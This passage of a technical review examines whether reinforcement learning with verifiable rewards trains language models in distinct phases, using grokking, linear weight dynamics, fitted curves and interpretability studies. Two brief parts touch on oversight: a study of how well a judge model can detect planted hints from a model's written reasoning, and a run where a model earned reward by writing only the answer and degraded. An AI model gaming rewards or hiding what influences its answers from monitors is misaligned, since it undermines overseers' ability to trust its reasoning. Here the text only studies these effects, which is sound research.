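Only the Long Arithmetic runs tested whether the starting model changes the speed of learning. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on different mixes of solution lengths, then applied reinforcement learning. Depending on the mix, the model either settled on the best pattern quickly or struggled before settling on it. This is fairly direct evidence that the starting model can move a boundary between phases, though fine-tuning may also have changed how well the model carried out each pattern.

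A poor start can also trap a model permanently. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, give an example in which the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability and the model writes two more digits. Writing 1 twice always earns the reward, while writing 2 twice earns it only if the prompt is 1. If the model writes 1 with probability p at each step, a 1 leads to success with probability p and a 2 with probability (1 − p)/2. Training therefore favours 1 only if p is above 1/3. Below that, the model learns to write 2 and its success rate settles at 50%. Training can favour the worse answer here because the value of each digit depends on the other, whereas in the pattern-selection theory every pattern has a fixed success rate.

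### A long plateau and a sudden jump

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report one of the sharpest boundaries in a pretrained language model in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on programming puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. In the HAS puzzle family, the program must accept a tape only if it contains a given sequence, such as blue-red-red-red. The team created the programming language for these puzzles, so the model couldn't have learned it in pretraining.

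The untrained model solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each, so its average success rate is probably below about 0.02%. Even at that rate, the 768 rollouts in each training step would produce only about one success every six steps. GRPO made no progress when the reward required a program to pass every test.

The team next rewarded the share of tests that each program passed. This reward levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no fully correct programs, but it gave the model a usable starting point. After the team switched back to the strict reward, the share of fully correct programs stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then climbed rapidly to nearly 100%.

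Competition between patterns could explain why the partial reward levelled off. A program that rejects every tape passes every test where rejection is correct, so it receives some partial reward and competes with better programs. Under the strict reward it receives nothing, which removes the competition.

Two sample programs for the same puzzle illustrate the improvement. The program from before training rejects a tape at the first wrong colour, so it can find the sequence only at the start, while the program from after training continues searching past wrong colours. As printed, the earlier program also omits labels that the language requires, so part of what the model learned early on may have been the correct format.

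Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, a term for when a model memorises its training examples and only much later generalises to new ones. But this model was still failing on its training problems during the plateau. The jump may also have been less sudden than it looks. A success rate that doubles every 50 steps takes over 300 steps to rise from 0.01% to 1%, and that growth is almost invisible on a linear scale. A logarithmic scale would show whether the model was improving during the plateau.

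The team tried two ways to make the jump happen earlier. The first put earlier successful solutions back into training, which worked but slowed the final climb. The second also added feedback from failed tests, which brought the jump sooner but made training less stable.

Another experiment used easier puzzles instead of the partial reward. The model first trained on basic families and then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. Practice matching colour patterns prepared it to master HAS, but practice treating colours as binary digits did not. A smooth range of difficulty therefore isn't enough if the easier problems teach the wrong skill.

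Huang and colleagues cite the jump as an example of the behaviour their theory explains, but it fits only loosely. In their theory, the model makes hidden progress during a plateau by training on shorter problems it has already mastered. In the main HAS run, the model had not mastered any problems when the plateau began. The run with colour-matching puzzles fits the theory more closely.

In another experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the same model to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. The untrained model could already solve some of the basic problems, so the strict reward worked without a warm-up. Reward stayed near zero until about step 200, then jumped to about 70%. On a harder family of Manufactoria problems, which requires adding colours to the front of the tape, the model never wrote a correct program, even with the partial reward.

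### Predictions about moving a boundary

The table shows what each theory implies about changing the training problems or the starting model. Some of these predictions follow from the equations, but the researchers do not state them.

| Change | Implicit curriculum | Pattern selection | Evidence from pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add problems of intermediate length | Shorter plateaus | No direct prediction | Supported in multiplication |
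| Train only on long problems | Little or no progress | No direct prediction | Supported in 5-digit multiplication with the 1.5B model |
| Use a stronger starting model | Longer problems are learnable from the start | The slow stage shortens or disappears | Consistent in multiplication, but the two models differ in many ways |
| Fine-tune on worked solutions first | The model can get past the initial limit | Faster if the solutions favour the best pattern | Supported in Long Arithmetic for pattern selection |
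| Add problems on which the second-best pattern fails | No direct prediction | Shorter slow stage | No direct test in these studies |

In these experiments, researchers did not try to move the boundary between execution and planning. They could do so by training the same base model in two runs, one with problems of intermediate length and one without, and measuring execution and planning separately at each checkpoint. Both runs would need the same hardest problems and the same number of training steps. If problem difficulty sets the boundary, it should come at a different step in each run.

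## Runs that change steadily, without visible phases

A training run can appear to have phases even when the model changes at a constant rate. Recent measurements suggest that many RLVR runs are close to steady, with the weights and the log-probabilities of individual tokens following nearly straight lines for most of training. But the measurements are too coarse to rule out a sharp change, and steady change inside a model can still alter its behavior.

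### Weights and tokens that follow straight lines

*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 runs on seven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, six derived from Qwen and one from Llama. The runs used GRPO and two related algorithms, REINFORCE++ and GSPO, mostly on mathematics problems.

The team fitted a straight line to each weight's value across the checkpoints and computed R², the share of the variation that the line explains. An R² of 1 means the weight moved at a constant rate. They left out weights that never changed.

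To measure outputs, they used the base model to generate 64 solutions to each problem in a set from AIME 2024. They then computed the log-probability of every token in these solutions under each checkpoint, and fitted a line to each token's values across checkpoints. Because the solutions were fixed, any change in log-probability came from the model.

| | Median R², weights | Median R², tokens |
|---|---|---|
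| Twelve RLVR runs | 0.73–0.87 | 0.73–0.84 |
| One supervised fine-tuning run | 0.43 | 0.34 |

The RLVR values reflect a real drift, since a weight that wandered at random would have an R² of only about 0.44 on average. The comparison with fine-tuning is less informative because that run used a different model, different data, and a learning rate a thousand times the usual RLVR rate.

Wang and colleagues attribute the straight lines to noise. Errors in the credit for individual tokens mostly cancel out over many updates, which leaves a steady push towards patterns that recur in successful answers. When they randomly reversed the training signal for some tokens during fine-tuning, the median R² of the weights rose from 0.43 to 0.58. This supports the explanation, but the R² was still below that of every RLVR run, and too much noise lowered it again.

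They also prove that the GRPO gradient keeps nearly the same direction while the model stays close to its starting point. The proof assumes that each answer's effect on the weights barely changes during training, which comes close to assuming the result. Even under this assumption, the gradient's size varies in proportion to √(p/(1 − p)), where p is the success rate, so it grows fourfold as p rises from 20% to 80%.

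### A sharp boundary can pass the test

Wang and colleagues count an R² above 0.7 as strong linearity. That threshold is too low to rule out phases, because some simple paths with phases also exceed it, assuming many evenly spaced checkpoints.

| Path of a weight | R² of the straight-line fit |
|---|---|
| Rises at a constant rate | 1.00 |
| Rises for the first half of the run, then stops | 0.80 |
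| Stays constant except for one jump at the midpoint | 0.75 |

A weight that stopped changing halfway through the run would have about the same R² for a linear fit as the typical weight in these runs. Plotting the residuals would help reveal a phase boundary, because a boundary shared across weights would leave a similar bend in many of them at the same step.

The extrapolation tests are stronger evidence. The team took the weights at steps t₀ and t₁ of a run and projected them to a later step t without further training:

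W_t = W_t₀ + β(W_t₁ − W_t₀), with β = (t − t₀)/(t₁ − t₀)

With anchors at steps 0 and 300, accuracy on AIME 2024 improved until the projection reached about step 900 (β = 3), then fell. The direction from the first 300 steps was evidently still useful for the equivalent of another 600 steps. The team attributes the later fall to small errors in the estimated slopes, which grow with β. A change of direction in the real run would also make the projection's accuracy fall.

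The team got further with shorter projections, alternating 20 steps of real training with 100 projected steps. The model passed 38% on AIME 2024 after 180 real steps, compared with 1,100 for the ordinary run. Those nine cycles total 1,080 steps, so the projected steps improved the model nearly as much as real ones would have. But the method measures the direction again in each cycle, so it could also work in a run that changed direction several times.

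Projecting the model's outputs instead of its weights raised the average over four benchmarks from 44.8% to 46.7%. The largest relative gain was on a coding benchmark, where the ordinary run scored 17.9%. Ordinary checkpoints in the weight experiment had scored 27–29% on the same benchmark, so part of that gain probably comes from a weak baseline.

The straight lines also have exceptions. Layer normalisation weights, which control the scale of a model's internal activity, don't fit a straight line well, and the team suggests that they settle early. Changes also stop being linear near entropy collapse. The team expects that changing the mix of problems during a run would produce several straight segments instead of one.

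The start of training may be the most important exception. Wang and colleagues recommend placing the first anchor 20–30% of the way through the available steps, to avoid an unstable early stretch. In the format-only run, nearly all the improvement came within 15 steps, which would fall well inside that stretch. The extrapolation tests also used checkpoints from the DeepScaleR recipe. A run that looks linear by one measure can still have a similar run that reverses direction by another: when Hu, Cai and colleagues ran a version of this recipe on the same base model, correct answers shortened until about step 100 and then lengthened.

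The token results differ from the usual account, in which execution improves before planning. "Wait", "but" and "therefore" changed a lot, mostly linearly, while many of the tokens that barely changed belonged to calculations. That makes sense for models that could already calculate, and it fits the planning-token study's finding that a distilled Llama had no distinct early phase. At least one planning word, "alternatively", became less likely. The method scores only text from the base model, so it would miss any strategy that the model began to write later.

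### How a constant rate produces a slow start and a plateau

Accuracy curves bend partly because accuracy must stay between 0% and 100%. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), have no such limits. For example, a model's log-odds of solving a problem might start at −4 and rise by 0.02 at every step.

| Step | Log-odds | Accuracy | Gain over the previous 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | |
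| 100 | −2 | 12% | 10 points |
| 200 | 0 | 50% | 38 points |
| 300 | 2 | 88% | 38 points |
| 400 | 4 | 98% | 10 points |

In this example, each step multiplies the odds of success by 1.02. As in Bay and Yearick's simplest case, the curve has a slow start, a rapid rise and a plateau, although the model learns a single thing throughout. A stronger model that started at log-odds of −1, a 27% success rate, would skip the slow start and reach 73% after 100 steps. It would appear to skip a phase only because it started further along the same curve.

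A mixture of easy and hard problems can produce two separate rises. In the next example, half the problems start at log-odds of −2 and half at −10, and both halves improve by 0.02 per step.

| Step | Easier half | Harder half | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0% | 6% |
| 200 | 88% | 0.2% | 44% |
| 300 | 98% | 2% | 50% |
| 400 | 99.8% | 12% | 56% |
| 600 | 100% | 88% | 94% |

Average accuracy gains 38 points in the first 200 steps, 12 in the next 200 and 38 in the last 200, but plotting log-odds separately for each group of problems would show two parallel lines. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that the model finished learning one skill, stalled and then discovered another.

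The same arithmetic applies to words. If a token starts with a probability of 0.01% and its log-probability rises by 0.001 per step, its probability is 0.07% after 2,000 steps, 0.5% after 4,000 and 4% after 6,000. On a plot with a linear scale, the token would seem absent for thousands of steps and then rise sharply. This could partly explain the late spike of "wait" in R1-Zero.

### S-shaped curves fitted to real runs

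Nimmaturi, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Scaling Laws for Efficient GRPO Training of Large Reasoning Models*, report three phases in the reward curves of four Llama and Qwen models. To save memory, they stored the models at low precision and trained only small added matrices. Reward rises slowly for the first 10% of the run, rapidly from 10% to 20%, and hardly at all after that. They suggest that the model is learning to interpret the reward signal during the slow start, but they identified the phases from reward alone.

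The S-shaped part of their fitted curve is

0.401 / (1 + exp(−39.875 × (t − 0.1)))

where t is the fraction of the run completed. At t = 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, this reaches 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98% of its full height. These are the same percentages as in the log-odds example. Half of the rise therefore falls within the "slow" first phase, and the curve is steepest at 10%, not at the 20% mark where the text puts the inflection point.

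The paper also proposes a power law, in which the gap to the maximum reward shrinks in proportion to the step number raised to the power −0.3. That curve closes half the gap by step 10 and slows down from the first step, so it lacks the slow start of the S-shaped formula. Nimmaturi and colleagues say that both formulas closely match the data, especially on the plateau. The S-shaped term is also only 0.4 high, while the reward of the 8B Llama model levels off at about 20.8. These fits are therefore weak evidence even for describing the runs as having three phases.

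Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use an S-shaped curve for prediction and don't interpret its parts as skills. Their formula gives the share f of the eventual gain that a run has achieved after using an amount of compute C:

f = 1 / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Rearranging the formula gives

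ln(f/(1 − f)) = B × ln(C/C_mid)

so the log-odds of f rise in a straight line when one plots them against the logarithm of compute. With B = 1, f is 20% at a quarter of C_mid, 50% at C_mid and 80% at four times C_mid. This curve is S-shaped on a logarithmic axis. On an ordinary axis, it is steepest at the very beginning and has no slow start at all. The choice of axis can therefore create or remove a phase.

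The team trained an 8B model for 7,400 steps, or 100,000 GPU-hours, and measured its pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems every 100 steps. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the rest of the run. If the model had found a much better way of solving problems in the second half, its pass rate should have risen above the curve. The match is therefore good evidence against a late breakthrough in that run, but not against a late change in method that didn't affect the pass rate's trend.

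Khatri and colleagues usually leave the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits because this makes the fits more stable. If every step took the same time, this excludes about the first 110 steps of the long run, which is more than enough to hide a short format phase.

Most runs are also too short to establish the S shape. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-shaped formula with a simpler one, in which reward rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute and never levels off. Both explained over 99% of the variation on average within the range used for fitting. The plateau usually appears only late in training, after most runs with limited compute have ended.

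A slow start can also come from the optimiser, the program that turns gradients into updates. Many optimisers have momentum, so each update partly repeats earlier ones and training takes time to reach full speed. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) derives the slow start, rapid phase and plateau from one equation, in which momentum and delays in the updates cause the slow start. The resulting curve fitted three models trained on GSM8K, with groups of 4 and 16 rollouts. A simple test would be to switch momentum off, which should shorten the slow start if the explanation is right.

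### A small model at 13 checkpoints

If a model's reasoning improves in phases, its internal activity might change in phases too. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for such changes in OLMo-2-1B, an open model with one billion parameters. They tested 13 checkpoints, from step 200 to step 2,600, on GSM8K.

The researchers took problems that the model had solved correctly and planted a mistake in an early step by adding 3 to a number, swapping an operator such as plus for minus, or rescaling a result. The model then wrote the rest of the solution, and the researchers trained probes (simple classifiers) to recognise the planted mistakes from its internal activity.

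For the mistake of adding 3, the AUROC of these probes stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints, where 0.5 is chance. That range is about as wide as the uncertainty of a single measurement. The other two kinds of mistake varied even less. Another probe, trained to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones, reached 0.93 at the final answer token but did little better than chance at the reasoning steps. Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changed how the model gives its answers, not how it represents arithmetic mistakes.

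The result is evidence against a phase in which the model becomes much better at noticing arithmetic mistakes. But it comes from only one small model and one set of grade-school problems, and the model improved little over the period. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a gain of three problems out of 128. A larger improvement might produce clearer internal changes.

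The model's behaviour could also change while the AUROC stays constant, if the model has the same information about a mistake at every checkpoint but gradually learns to act on it. The researchers recorded whether the model still reached the right answer after each planted mistake, so comparing how often it did so at each checkpoint would test this directly.

The checkpoints leave gaps at points in training where phases would matter. The first checkpoint is from step 200, long after format learning would normally be over. The 0.93 figure shows that early and late checkpoints differ at the answer token, but not whether they diverged steadily or at one step. Testing neighbouring checkpoints against each other would show which happened.

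### Features that rise from near zero

In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH problems for 58 steps and used a sparse autoencoder to break its internal activity into 24,576 features. The scores of 13 features started near zero and rose throughout the run. One of these features responds to the phrase "The final answer is" followed by a box, and another to openings such as "Identify the condition". The researchers conclude that RLVR builds reasoning behaviours that the base model lacks.

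That conclusion is too strong, given how they chose and scored the features. They trained the autoencoder only on the model from step 58, so its features are the ones that best describe the finished model. It could easily miss a feature that mattered early and then disappeared. Du and colleagues avoided this problem by training theirs on checkpoints from the whole run.

An active feature can also score near zero, because the score compares its share of all activity on reasoning words with its share on other words. A feature that contributes 0.1% of the activity on both kinds of words scores about zero, even if it is active throughout the text. If training raises its share on reasoning words to 0.3%, the feature will look new, though it has only become more selective.

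Even if the features are new, they are weak evidence for a sequence of phases. The 13 features rise along similar curves, including the one for the final answer and the one for breaking a problem into parts. If the model had learned format first and planning later, the final-answer feature should have levelled off while the other was still low.

Another run in the same study has a much clearer sequence. The team trained the model on a single geometry problem for which it sometimes got the reward by writing only the answer. Average response length fell from 511 tokens to 46, mostly within the first 20 steps, and accuracy on other problems dropped afterward, from 65.0% to 48.4% on MATH-500. But in this run the model was losing a skill because the training problem was unsuitable.

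### Steady weights and changing behaviour

A model's weights can change nearly linearly during training while its behaviour undergoes a real change, because generating text means selecting one token over others. Suppose the model can either calculate directly or check its set-up first. At step 0, calculating directly scores 2 points higher, and this lead shrinks by 0.01 per step.

| Step | Lead of calculating directly | Checks first, when sampling | Checks first, with greedy decoding |
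|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 12% | Never |
| 100 | 1 | 27% | Never |
| 300 | −1 | 73% | Always |
| 400 | −2 | 88% | Always |

The model switches completely at step 200 with greedy decoding, but changes gradually with sampling. The difference in behaviour is real, but the sharp boundary comes from how the researcher generates answers. Sparse autoencoders have a similar threshold, since they keep only the strongest features at each token. A feature that grows at a constant rate can go unrecorded until it is strong enough to be kept, and then seem to appear suddenly.

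In the artificial grammar, the model went from applying single rules to merging them over roughly 7,500 iterations, which researchers confirmed with a program. A steady shift in preference could have produced this change, but nobody has reported whether the weights in that run changed linearly.

Linear change is also compatible with a shifting bottleneck. If accuracy is the product of planning and execution, better plans raise accuracy more as execution improves, even if both skills improve from the first step. Linear change is harder to reconcile with the stronger claim that planning starts to improve only after execution has levelled off, because the updates would then have to change direction.

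Extrapolation could test that claim with little compute. Researchers would take two checkpoints from the supposed execution phase, project the weights forward and have the resulting model solve problems. If the model used more varied planning phrases, or merged rules in the grammar, the later behaviour would need no new direction of learning. If the only change were greater certainty in its calculations, that would support a separate planning phase. Wang and colleagues report the accuracy of their projected models but not how those models solved the problems.

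### A boundary drawn at step 300

Researchers can also create a phase by dividing a run into "early" and "late". In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) studied whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. (A different Xiong compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning.) They planted hints in problems and had a second model judge the reasoning. Their score multiplies the judge's accuracy on positive cases by its accuracy on negative ones, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

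They trained two models for 800 steps and split each run at step 300. The early gain is the best score within the first 300 steps minus the base model's score. The late gain is the further improvement on that best score. For training on mathematics, the early gain averaged 0.11 and the late gain −0.04. With all the training data combined, the gains were 0.15 and 0.09. The early gain was larger for all six training mixes they compared this way.

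A smooth curve with no boundary between phases can give similar numbers. For example, a score whose total gain after t steps is 0.20 × (1 − exp(−t/300)) rises more and more slowly from the start.

| Where the analyst splits the run | Early gain | Late gain, up to step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 100 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Step 200 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Step 300 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Step 400 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

The model is the same in every row, but most of its gain counts as late when the run is split at step 100 and as early when it is split at step 300.

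Taking the best early score adds a further bias. If the true score never changed but each measurement varied by a few hundredths, the best of several early checkpoints would usually score above the base model, and later checkpoints would count as a gain only if they beat that inflated score. Noise alone can therefore produce an apparent early improvement followed by little or no further gain.

The slowdown is probably real. Xiong and colleagues describe a rapid rise followed by stagnation or a slight decline in most of their evaluations, which is more than the split alone could produce. But step 300 is a convenient place to divide the runs, not a boundary they measured. To look for a boundary, researchers could fit a smooth curve and a curve with a break at an unknown step to some of the runs, then check which better predicts runs with other seeds. If there is a real boundary, the break should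 come at about the same step in each run.
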